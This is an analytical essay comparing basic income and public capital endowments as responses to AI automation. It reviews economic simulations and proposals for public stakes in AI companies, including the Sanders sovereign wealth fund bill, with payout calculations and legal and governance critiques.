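Workers can only partly insure themselves against automation by buying shares in AI companies. Founders and early investors hold much of the most valuable AI stock privately, where ordinary investors cannot buy it, and some of the companies that will profit may not exist yet. A one-time compulsory levy could reach existing private companies, but only a tax or a repeated levy would reach future ones. Shares in AI companies would also be poor insurance if competition made AI so cheap that it replaced workers without earning its developers much profit. A fund holding the whole stock market would do better in that case, since some of the gains would go to companies that use AI.

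If insurance arranged beforehand fails, governments can still redistribute afterwards. In Chen's most extreme example, the economy grows tenfold but the typical household's consumption halves. A 30% tax on the consumption of AI's owners would raise that household's consumption to 3.5 times its original level, even if the government wasted 27% of the revenue. This result assumes the government still has the power to collect the tax.

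### The Stanford simulation

*Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, provides the most detailed comparison of UBI and UBC. Its model has 17 regions that cover 99% of the world's population. People in the model are born, work, raise children, save, retire and die. Each belongs to one of three skill groups: the top 4% of earners, the next 20%, and the bottom 76%. Firms switch to more automated production when capital is cheap compared with labour.

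In the main scenario, automation proceeds ten times as fast as before, and the US capital share rises from about 34% to 60% by 2060. American GDP in 2050 is 71% or 75% higher than it would otherwise have been (the paper gives both figures), but world GDP is almost unchanged because savings are scarce. American firms want to invest far more, while people everywhere save less because they expect to be richer later. Interest rates rise sharply instead of drifting below 3%, and investment leaves countries where labour is still cheap. China does not adopt the most advanced technology until 2046.

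The faster automation makes Americans born in 2020 better off, by 49% if they are low-skilled and 70% if they are high-skilled. Pay diverges much more, with yearly labour income rising between 2022 and 2060 by $10,000 for the low-skilled group and $350,000 for the high-skilled. In a harsher version, automation also increases demand for the most skilled workers at the expense of everyone else. The bottom 76%'s share of national income then falls from 22% to 4%, and every low-skilled American born before 2060 is worse off.

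Benzell and Ye test a universal basic income of $5,000 a year with several sources of funding. Their version of universal basic capital is a savings scheme rather than a gift of shares. Americans aged 21 to 35 outside the top 4% of earners get $500 a year until 2030 and face a penalty if they spend their savings early. Benzell and Ye set the penalty high enough to increase each person's savings by about $50,000.

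| Policy | Who gains | Who loses | Effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI from a higher tax on top incomes | The low-skilled, more than with other taxes | The middle- and high-skilled | About 2% to 3% lower by 2050 |
| UBI from a tax on consumption | The low-skilled | The middle- and high-skilled | About 2% to 3% lower by 2050 |
| UBI from a corporate tax in the US alone | Nobody | Every group | Lower growth as firms leave |
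| UBC savings scheme | The low-skilled born from 1980 to 2009 | The middle-skilled, and people in the long run | 0.5% lower by 2050 and 5% lower by 2100 |

These results do not show that cash is better than capital. The UBC scheme makes young people save more than they want to, which counts as a loss in the model. Benzell and Ye acknowledge that anyone who thinks the young are too impatient should give that loss less weight. The two policies also differ in size, since $50,000 at a 4% payout rate provides $2,000 a year, less than half of the UBI.

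In the model, GDP falls even though Americans save more. Capital moves freely around the world, so most of the extra savings are invested abroad and add little to the global total. The taxes that pay for the subsidy reduce output, and recipients work less in middle age because they have income from capital. These explanations are plausible for 2050 but not for 2100, when the subsidy will have ended 70 years earlier and the youngest recipients will be about 91. The estimate of a 5% loss therefore deserves little weight.

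The result on corporate tax matters more for endowments. If firms can leave, a UBI funded by taxing their profits in one country may fail, while a stake of the same size would keep paying. Benzell and Ye did not simulate such a stake, so they did not test the comparison most relevant to endowments.

### Nayebi's condition for a basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI must become before its profits can pay every American adult $12,000 a year. This would cost about $3.1 trillion, or 11% of GDP. The condition is

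B / Y = Θ × (1 − c) × R

B is the total cost of the UBI and Y is GDP. Θ is the public's share of the profits, from either a stake or a tax. A fraction c goes on running and overseeing the AI systems, and R is the share of GDP that goes to capital doing automated tasks. R increases with AI's productivity γ, measured as a multiple of what automation could do before AI:

R = C × γ^(1/σ)

C depends on saving, depreciation and the share of tasks that machines can do, which Nayebi fixes at 42%. The parameter σ, set at 0.66, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Nayebi also assumes that automation creates no new jobs. Solving for γ gives the threshold:

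γ* = [(B / Y) / (Θ × (1 − c) × C)]^σ

Nayebi sets Θ, the public's share of profits, at 14.5%, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate. If costs take half of the profits, AI must be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. Raising Θ to a third lowers this productivity threshold to about three times. A larger share reduces the total profit needed, but the threshold falls less than proportionally because profits in the model rise faster than productivity. Multiplying Θ by 2.3 divides the threshold by 2.3^0.66, or about 1.7.

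The first of these results is impossible because capital cannot receive more than all of national income. R therefore cannot exceed 1, but Nayebi's formula lets it grow without limit. With Θ at 14.5% and c at 50%, the public could receive at most 0.145 × 0.5 = 7.25% of GDP, however productive AI becomes. To pay 11%, capital income would have to be about 152% of GDP. The forecasts that AI could fund the UBI by 2028 with rapid progress, or by 2052 with slow progress, fail for the same reason unless the public's share rises.

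The condition itself is sound and useful, however. It gives the share of capital income that the public would need in order to pay 11% of GDP:

| Capital's share of GDP | Public share needed if half goes on costs | Public share needed with no such costs |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 28% |
| 60% | 37% | 18% |
| 80% | 28% | 14% |
| 100% | 22% | 11% |

The true figure probably lies between the last two columns. National accounts already subtract wages and electricity to calculate capital income, so deducting another half is probably too much. But firms also have to replace worn-out machines, and AI chips become obsolete quickly. If the capital share reached 60%, as in the Stanford simulation, a UBI of $1,000 a month would require between a fifth and a third of all capital income, not just of AI companies' profits.

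Nayebi also finds that monopoly lowers the threshold, because a few dominant firms earn larger profits that the government can capture. This is a weak argument for tolerating monopolies, because customers pay for those profits through higher prices, so a UBI of $12,000 would buy less.

### Where the newer models disagree

Economists disagree most about whether to tax capital. Korinek and Lockwood argue that as long as people consume most of what the economy produces, governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes, because taxing the normal return on capital discourages investment. Growiec and colleagues favour UBC or capital taxes, but their model does not specify how people decide to save, so it cannot measure how much investment would fall.

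Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 25% consumption tax takes $20 of every $100 people spend, including spending from existing wealth. Using the revenue to fund equal payments is therefore similar to taking a fifth of all existing capital, taxing wages at 20%, and sharing the proceeds equally. However, the owners of capital would pay gradually, as they spent their wealth.

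That approach would fail if AI systems, or a few very rich owners, reinvested nearly everything instead of consuming it. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. In the simplest version of their model, the best tax rate is about 4% a year, rising to about 11% under other plausible assumptions. A higher tax rate, like a higher endowment payout rate, provides more now but leaves less capital to grow.

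*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests policies on 2,000 simulated households whose investments earn different returns. Wossnig measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal wealth and 1 when one person has everything. Without any policy, the coefficient settles at 0.63. An income tax that funds a universal basic income reduces it only to 0.58, while a 2% annual wealth tax reduces it to 0.15, even after allowing for tax avoidance and wealth moved abroad.

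This does not contradict Growiec and colleagues' finding that a UBI funded by capital taxes reduces inequality, because they measure income and Wossnig measures wealth. Extra income does not necessarily become wealth, as in the OpenResearch study. The 0.15 is also too optimistic, because the wealth tax transfers shares to the state at their accounting value without affecting share prices, and the state gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy's capital.

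Wossnig also simulates a citizens' wealth fund that pays dividends alongside a UBI, with an income tax of only 15%. The government goes bankrupt because it has promised far more than it collects, and public ownership neither causes nor prevents this.

The models also disagree about which assets will be valuable. Growiec and colleagues expect AI software to become abundant and the computers and robots that run it to become scarce. A tax on AI use, such as a charge per unit of text a model generates, would then raise less and less relative to the economy. Wossnig assumes instead that competition drives down the returns on robots and computers, while the owners of the best AI models keep charging a premium. A public stake limited to AI developers could therefore end up with a shrinking share of income if Growiec and colleagues are right, as could a stake limited to chip and robot makers if Wossnig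 is right. A stake in all firms avoids having to choose, but it would gain less than a stake in the winners.

Countries that import their AI face a harder problem. In Wossnig's simulation, the premium, about an eighth of output, leaves the country as licence fees that ordinary corporate taxes and robot taxes largely miss, and foreigners eventually own about 70% of the country's capital. The government can tax AI revenue where customers pay it, or tax the fees as they leave the country. It cannot easily force a foreign company to hand over shares, so most countries would have to buy a stake in the leading AI companies at the market price. Such a stake could insure people against losing their wages, but it would not by itself make them richer on average.

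## Plans to give the public shares in AI companies, and what they would pay

Proposals to give the public shares in AI companies range from a 5% stake in a few AI developers to a 50% stake in the American AI industry. The largest proposal now before Congress would at first pay each person about $1,000 a year.

### The main proposals

Sam Altman of OpenAI published an early plan of this kind in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. His American Equity Fund would tax large companies 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and tax private land at the same rate in cash. Each adult citizen would get an equal part of the shares and the money. Altman estimated that within a decade the fund could pay about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults, assuming that companies and land roughly doubled in value. People could spend the money as they liked but could not sell or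 borrow against their future payments.

OpenAI's recent ideas are much smaller. The company proposed its Public Wealth Fund in April 2026. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to put the same share into a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. Altman's 2021 levy would have collected as large a share in two years, from far more companies. The Decoder reports that the talks had gone on for over a year but were still "conceptual", and that the plan might need an act of Congress. One option was to put the shares into Trump Accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*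 (2026).

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stayed out of the June discussions about government stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned universal capital accounts in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Amodei also suggested a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax would pay for it, according to Huamani's *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (2026).

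In October Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and perhaps more as the company grows. Bailey (2026), in *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public*, estimates that the shares would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation the company reportedly wants for its stock market listing. The fund could make direct payments to particular people, among other uses. Bailey wants children to get a stake. Divided among the roughly 70 million children with Trump Accounts, $100 billion would be about $1,430 each, more than the federal deposit. But the fund is a charitable gift, so nobody has a legal right to a share of it.

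President Trump supports the general idea. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). His administration has announced about 30 deals for stakes in companies and now owns 10% of the chip maker Intel (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*). It paid for the Intel shares with grant money that Congress had already approved for chip makers. No such mechanism existed for a public stake in AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a president cannot create one by executive order (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

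| Plan | Source of the shares | Owner | Payout | Votes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund | Yearly levy of 2.5% on large companies | Individual adults | Shares and cash every year | Unclear | Essay from 2021 |
| Berggruen and Gardels's UBC | Bought with taxes, or handed over by technology companies | Individuals | Investment returns | Depends on the version | Proposal |
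| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | 5% from each leading American developer | Public fund, or perhaps Trump Accounts | Dividends, as in Alaska | Unclear | Early talks in July 2026 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | The fund | Possibly payments to some people | Unclear | Announced in October 2026 |
| Sanders's bill | Compulsory levy of 50% on AI companies | Federal fund | 5% of its value a year, if Congress approves | Federal commission | Introduced in June 2026 |

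### The Sanders bill

The most detailed plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a 50% tax on the ownership of large AI companies, payable only in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, which would then own half the company, and every existing owner's percentage stake would halve. If a company has several classes of shares, the government would get the same mix as the existing owners, so founders who control a company through shares with extra votes would see their share of the votes halve too.

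The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI data centres, AI chips and computers, advanced robots, or AI models that took at least 10^25 calculations to train. OpenAI and chip makers such as Nvidia would each owe half their shares. The tax would not phase in gradually, so a company would owe nothing at $199 million in AI sales but half its shares at $201 million.

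AI companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The two parts could not share directors, lend to each other or run joint ventures. The draft would also bar any entity with a business outside AI from holding an AI company. Read literally, that could stop banks and insurers from owning the shares.

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would run the fund. The president would appoint the members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would vote the shares and place as many directors on each company's board as it could. Those directors would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even if that reduced the company's profits. With exactly half the votes, the commission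 could block any decision that shareholders vote on, but it would need the support of at least one other shareholder to pass one.

Each year the government could pay out 5% of the fund's average value, minus running costs. Congress would have to approve the spending, and could use the money for health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. The payments would therefore be as easy to cut as Alaska's dividend, and the plan would not give people an asset they could sell.

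According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares. The fund would bear half of any loss in the companies' value, and the payments would shrink with it.

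The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, as Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted in June. It expires when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would then have to reintroduce it.

### Payments per person

If a group of companies is worth V, the public owns a fraction s of it, the payout rate is p and N people share the money equally, each person receives

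payment = p × s × V / N

The table uses a population of 340 million and a payout rate of 4%. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the AI companies implies a total value of about $14 trillion. All listed American companies were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025.

| Public stake | Value | Value per person | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
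| 5% of a company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at $2 trillion | $100 billion | $294 | $12 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |
| 50% of all listed American companies | $35 trillion | $103,000 | $4,120 |
| Enough for $12,000 a year each | $102 trillion | $300,000 | $12,000 |

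At the bill's 5% payout rate, the $7 trillion fund would pay each person about $1,030 a year. A family of four would receive $4,120, which matters a great deal to a poor household but does not replace a wage. The estimate uses share prices from before any such levy. If investors valued the companies a quarter lower because they expected to lose half their stake to the government, the payment would be about $770 per person.

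If only a few AI developers gave the public 5% of their shares, the payments would be almost nothing. Even if every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5%, each person would get less than $2 a week.

Paying everyone $12,000 a year would require a fund of $102 trillion, assuming a 4% annual payout. That is more than half the net worth of all American households, which the Federal Reserve put at roughly $180 trillion in late 2025, and nearly one and a half times the value of the whole American stock market. If the government took every share in every listed American company, the same payout rate would provide only about $8,200 a person each year.

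Norway's public wealth fund has already reached that scale. It holds about $2 trillion for 5.6 million people, or more than $350,000 each. The fund started with oil money in 1996 and now owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government spends around 3% of it a year on public services instead of paying it to citizens. Norway's oil was worth far more per person than US AI companies are at current share prices.

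### How fast a fund would have to grow

A small fund could become large if AI companies grow as fast as their supporters expect. A fund that starts at F and grows at a yearly rate g, after inflation and payouts, reaches a target T after t years:

t = ln(T / F) / ln(1 + g)

| Fund at the start | Years to reach $102 trillion at 5% growth | At 10% | At 20% | Growth needed to get there in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
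| $50 billion | 156 | 80 | 42 | 46% a year |
| $700 billion | 102 | 52 | 27 | 28% a year |
| $7 trillion | 55 | 28 | 15 | 14% a year |

Payouts slow the growth. A $7 trillion fund that earns 10% a year would reach the target in 28 years if it paid out nothing, but in 46 years if it paid out 4% a year.

The AI industry would also have to be worth $204 trillion, more than American households own today, for half of it to be worth $102 trillion. This could happen if AI transforms the economy, which is also when people would most need the money. But with a 5% stake, the companies would have to be worth about $2,040 trillion, 11 times today's household wealth. A 5% stake therefore cannot provide a basic income on any plausible forecast, though it could be a useful start if the government added to it.

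### Companies that pay no dividends

The fund can pay people only in cash, and AI developers have little to spare. OpenAI expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026 and had committed more than $1.4 trillion to data centres, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, citing the Financial Times. A company with such large losses and commitments is unlikely to pay dividends for years.

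The usual reply is that an investor can sell shares instead. If a fund's shares rise 9% in a year and it sells 4% of them, it can distribute the cash and still end the year richer. This works for ordinary funds, but Sanders wants the public to keep its half of the companies. His bill says that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, though it does not forbid the commission from selling them. A fund that sold 5% of its shares every year would lose half its stake and half its votes in less than 14 years.

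For the fund to pay out $350 billion a year without selling shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends, because private shareholders would receive as much as the fund. That is about what all the companies in the S&P 500 paid in 2025. The chip makers could afford part of this, but the developers would have to borrow or cut investment, and either would reduce the growth the plan relies on.

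The bill lets the Treasury value shares in unlisted companies at the price of the latest deal. If a few optimistic investors pay a very high price for a small number of shares, the fund's value rises on paper and it owes a larger payout, though it might never find buyers for the shares it holds at that price.

### AI companies or the whole market

Economists disagree about whether AI developers or chip makers will make most of the profit, and cheap AI could instead benefit the people and businesses that use it. The Sanders bill covers chip makers and data centres as well as developers, so the public's return would depend less on which of them profits than it would under OpenAI's plan. But the bill leaves out the banks, hospitals and factories that might profit from using cheap AI.

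The example below compares two funds that both start at $7 trillion. One owns half of the AI companies, and the other owns a tenth of the whole stock market. In this simplified example, AI companies account for $14 trillion of the market's $70 trillion. Each fund pays out 5% of its value, divided among 340 million people.

| Outcome | Half of the AI companies | A tenth of the whole market |
|---|---|---|
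| Today | $1,030 each | $1,030 each |
| AI companies triple in value, other companies stay the same | $3,090 each | $1,440 each |
| AI companies halve in value, other companies gain 50% | $510 each | $1,340 each |

The fund that owns part of everything pays about the same whether or not the AI companies do well, so it is better insurance for people who don't know which companies will succeed. The AI fund pays more than twice as much as the broad fund if its companies do well, and less than half as much if they don't.

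The government can take shares in one set of companies and later exchange them for shares in another. Alaska and Norway did something similar when they turned oil money into shares in companies all over the world. An AI fund could sell part of its stake each year and buy shares across the whole market. Sanders would probably object, because he wants the public to control AI as well as receive income from it. Owning a tenth of every company would give the public much less power over AI developers than owning half of each developer.

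### Investment and the courts

The bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including shares that companies give to employees, although Sanders's office calls the levy a "one-time" tax. A company would have to give the fund one free share for each new share it sells to an investor.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion after the first levy, with the fund and the private owners holding $500 billion each. The company then raises $100 billion from new investors, which brings its value to $1.1 trillion. The fund keeps its half, now worth $550 billion, and the new investors receive shares worth $100 billion. The earlier private owners are left with $450 billion. They have lost $50 billion, half of the money raised, even though the company has not wasted any of it.

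AI developers raise very large sums by selling shares, so this rule could reduce investment more than the first levy would. Companies could borrow instead, but heavy debts would make them more likely to fail. Congress could solve the problem by exempting shares that companies sell for cash. In the example, the fund's stake would then fall from 50% to about 45%, but nobody would lose money.

Analysts told The Center Square they expect the levy to drive AI companies abroad. To prevent this, the bill would still treat a company that moved its legal home overseas as American if its owners stayed mostly the same, or if its managers and much of its business remained in the United States. These rules would stop moves made only on paper, but they exempt companies with substantial operations in their new country and would not stop founders from starting their next company elsewhere.

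The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) calls the levy a seizure of property, and the companies would certainly make that argument in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Taxes are normally exempt, but this one could be paid only in a company's own shares. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them hand over. Lawyers could argue that the same rule applies to shares.

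A second challenge would concern the type of tax. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, which is unworkable for a tax on companies. Sanders calls the levy an excise on AI activity because excises are exempt from this rule. But judges might not accept the label, since the amount owed depends on who owns the company rather than on how much AI it sells. A cash tax on profits would be much safer legally. Donations would avoid both problems, but the companies would decide how much to give.

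Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the public has a claim to the shares. DeHaven points out that the funds in Norway and Alaska began with money from resources that the government owned or controlled. The bill treats AI as a public resource because it was trained on books, art, journalism and code that millions of people created. This is a reasonable argument for paying those people something, but it does not show that they are owed half. It also does little to justify taking half of a company that makes cooling systems or robots. A more general argument, that society may tax great wealth wherever it comes from, avoids these problems, but it is not a reason to single out AI.

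### Owning and regulating the same companies

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts that company. Axios points out that if the United States owned 5% of OpenAI, it would have a vested interest in decisions about whether to limit the release of a new model. News of OpenAI's offer came days after the US government delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. If such a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

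The companies may see a government stake as an advantage. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that they may want protection from regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A stake could also help justify their high valuations before they sell shares to the public, according to Universal Asset Owners. Existing owners who gave away 5% of a company would lose nothing if the gift raised its value by about 5.3%, because their remaining 95% would be worth as much as the whole company was before. The public might still gain from such a gift, but the government could weaken regulation in return.

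Government ownership also poses risks for the companies. DeHaven notes that the federal government buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and he doubts that it could stay neutral as an owner. A president could favour a company that cooperates or punish one that doesn't. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also warned in June against government stakes.

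The government already has some conflict of interest in regulating companies, because the Treasury takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, a larger claim than 5% of the shares would give it. It still regulates profitable industries, but a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favor that company over its rivals, which a tax does not. Altman's plan for all the leading developers to contribute equally would reduce that problem, though the government would still have a reason to protect them from newcomers that had not contributed.

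Large stakes create a similar problem with voters. If strict safety rules reduced the value of the AI industry by 10%, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $100. People might accept that for the sake of safety, but politicians would hear complaints about smaller payments long before anyone could prove that the rules had prevented a disaster.

Sanders sees ownership as a way to strengthen regulation. Regulators usually learn about a dangerous product from outside the company, whereas the commission's directors would sit in the meetings where executives decide whether to release it. The bill would protect these directors from lawsuits if they put safety ahead of profit. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies or work for them for five years after leaving, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. *How Public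 Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, similarly argues that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes.

These are serious safeguards, but the commission's five goals can conflict, and the bill doesn't rank them. Pausing model releases might improve public safety while threatening a company's solvency and its workers' jobs. The commissioners would have to choose, and their choice would depend on who appointed them.

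Competition could also suffer, which is the main concern of the centre-right American Action Forum. When one owner holds half of every rival, a price war between them costs that owner money. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate competitors, but this would be hard to enforce if the commission just never encouraged any of the companies to cut prices.

Non-voting shares would give the public income from AI companies while keeping politicians out of company decisions, but the government would still gain financially from lenient rules. A fund that held the whole market would weaken that incentive, because much of what one company gained from special treatment would come from other companies in the fund. A broad fund without votes is the better design for a plan whose main purpose is to pay people. Sanders would give up that design for the chance to control how companies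 develop AI.

### People in other countries

Nearly all these plans would pay only Americans. The Sanders bill says that AI's value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth must benefit humanity, but about 96% of humanity lives outside the United States. AI developers trained their models on the work of Nigerian journalists and Japanese programmers as well as American ones, so by the bill's reasoning, those people have a claim too. If everyone in the world shared the $350 billion yearly payout equally, each person would receive about $43, which is a small sum in a rich country but useful to a family living on two or three dollars a day.

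Some foreigners would lose money. Foreigners own a little under a fifth of American shares, through pension funds, public funds and private accounts. If they own a similar proportion of the AI companies, more than $1 trillion of the fund's $7 trillion would come from them. Norway's public fund, for example, would lose half its stake in every company that paid the levy, and Norwegians would get none of the payments.

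Countries that host an important part of the industry could copy the levy. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Other rich countries can buy shares at the market price, as Norway has done for decades.

Most poor countries can't afford to give their people shares in AI companies. Anthropic's pledge is worth about $300 for each American. A stake of that size for each of Nigeria's roughly 235 million people would cost about $70 billion, well above its federal government's yearly budget. Nigeria could tax the AI services its people buy, but this would raise little while incomes are low, and it would make AI more expensive for them.

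People in these countries therefore depend largely on what AI companies and their host governments choose to share. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits to benefit everyone in the world. A company would owe almost nothing unless its profits reached a noticeable fraction of world output, so the promise costs little to make today. It would be most valuable if a few companies came to dominate the world economy, but a court in one country might then struggle to make such powerful companies pay.

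## Owning capital compared with receiving cash

A promise to share AI's profits is worth little if nobody can enforce it. Supporters of capital endowments say owners are in a stronger position than people who depend on a yearly payment, because owners have legal title to their assets and often a vote in the companies. Supporters of a basic income reply that a payment protects people better if they cannot sell it or gamble it away.

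### Control over capital

The full ranking by Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, runs from no control over capital to direct control of machines:

| Arrangement | Citizens' control over capital |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | None; owners give what they choose |
| UBI | Citizens vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | The state also votes as a shareholder, and still gets dividends if a company moves abroad |
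| UBC | Citizens hold the shares and the votes themselves |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Citizens can also shut down particular machines |

Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. They include kill switches, which would let an owner stop or even destroy equipment, to show how far control could go. The order also depends on the details. For example, citizens may have more influence through a public fund that uses its votes aggressively than as millions of small shareholders who never vote.

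Even if control over capital is valuable, the government should not necessarily buy capital for people. Trammell and Ho compare the question to the choice between cash and food stamps. People with cash could buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or own no capital and trust that next year's payment will arrive.

They give three reasons why a government might still provide capital, and each supports a different design. One is that people may save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. In the OpenResearch study, participants saved hardly any of their $1,000 a month, although many had urgent needs to spend it on. A government could respond by investing the money for everyone and letting people opt out.

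Concentrated ownership can also harm people who had no part in a sale of shares. If someone sells shares to a billionaire at a fair price, both are satisfied, but the billionaire becomes slightly more powerful, which affects everyone else. In Trammell and Ho's extreme case, the richest owners could use armies of self-replicating drones to gain political power. An opt-out would not prevent this harm, so the argument supports a ban on selling.

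Economies of scale favour a public fund over individual accounts. A large fund can buy stakes in private companies that small investors cannot invest in, and it can vote shares on behalf of millions of people who would struggle to coordinate.

### Bargaining power without work

The argument for control is that people would lose bargaining power if machines did all the work. Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because employers needed skilled, literate workers, who lived close together in cities and could organise strikes. If strikes no longer threatened anyone, people living on a UBI would depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the machines and the state.

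Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, adds that a UBI leaves companies in charge of decisions about technology. They may even automate more aggressively if they know the government will support the workers they dismiss. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* draws on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that wide ownership spreads political power as well as income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also warns of dangers to democracy if workers own little capital, but cites Norway as a country that has spread the benefits of its wealth. Norway did this through a state fund, so individual ownership may not be necessary.

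Trammell and Ho counter that rich countries already pay pensions and disability benefits through an arrangement that does not require the recipients to be useful to anyone. Taxpayers fund a legal system that punishes anyone who cheats, and each keeps paying because the others would punish them too.

However, pensioners used to work, they vote in large numbers, and most workers expect to become pensioners themselves. Pensions show that a working majority will support people who cannot work, but they are weaker evidence that a small group of owners would support everyone else.

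Shares would not restore the power to strike either. Strikers withdraw labour that a company needs, but shareholders who want their money back can usually only sell to someone else, and the machines keep running. Kill switches would let the public stop the machines, but would also create a risk of sabotage and accidents. Without them, small owners have power over a company only if they vote together.

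### Whether ownership is safer from politicians

The record so far favours ownership, since Britain left children's existing accounts alone while Alaska cut its dividend. A legislature can cut a payment simply by approving less money, but taking back an account means confiscating a named person's property, which a court may stop.

Some regular payments have nevertheless lasted for generations. The United States has paid monthly Social Security pensions since 1940, although the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to them. Workers pay for these pensions through a separate tax and feel that they have earned them, which makes the pensions harder to cut. A UBI for people who have never had a job would lack that protection.

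Some recipients of a UBI might also not support it. *What is Work For?* (2026) discusses earlier research in which workers exposed to automation tended to vote for right-wing populist parties, which often oppose wider welfare payments. Government compensation did not stop this shift, possibly because people miss the status and purpose of a job. Dividends would not replace those either, but an existing account does not need a new vote every year.

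Legal title protects an asset better than it protects the income from that asset. If a person's shares pay $1,000 a year, a new 50% tax on dividends costs them as much as halving a $1,000 UBI. Rich shareholders would fight such a tax, which would give small owners powerful allies. But they would probably also oppose any levy on capital to pay for the next generation's endowments.

UBC automatically keeps pace with capital income. A UBI could do the same if the law tied it to capital income, and Growiec and colleagues expect that version to reduce inequality. Both policies also require a state that can enforce its laws, since shares don't protect the public if courts cannot make an owner pay. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income that autonomous AI systems keep for themselves is lost to the public, just like income that goes abroad.

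### The stake and the basic income

The disagreement over whether recipients should be free to spend the principal long predates current worries about AI. In *Why Stakeholding?* (2004), Ackerman and Alstott defend their proposed $80,000 grant for young adults against the basic income favored by the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. Van Parijs argues for basic income over the grant in Ackerman, Alstott and Van Parijs's *Redesigning Distribution* (2003), a volume of essays on the two ideas.

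Ackerman and Alstott would pay the grant in four yearly instalments of $20,000, starting at age 21. Recipients must have finished high school and avoided crime. Anyone who wanted a basic income could use the stake to buy an annuity, a contract that pays a regular income. But Van Parijs would not let people turn a basic income into a stake by selling their future payments or borrowing against them. Ackerman and Alstott therefore call basic income "a fancy name for a restraint on alienation", the legal term for a limit on selling or giving away property.

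A stake E that earns a real interest rate r can pay a yearly income a for T years before it runs out:

a = E × r / [1 − (1 + r)^(−T)]

If $80,000 earns 5% interest and is spent evenly over 44 years, it provides about $380 a month, close to the $400 that Ackerman and Alstott assume. At 2% it provides only about $230. Van Parijs calculates that the same yearly government budget would pay everyone aged 21 to 65 about $160 a month. The stake looks more generous because it earns interest for decades and because people already over 21 get nothing.

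Van Parijs also points out that Ackerman and Alstott want successful recipients to repay the stake with interest when they die, which makes the stake closer to a loan than an endowment.

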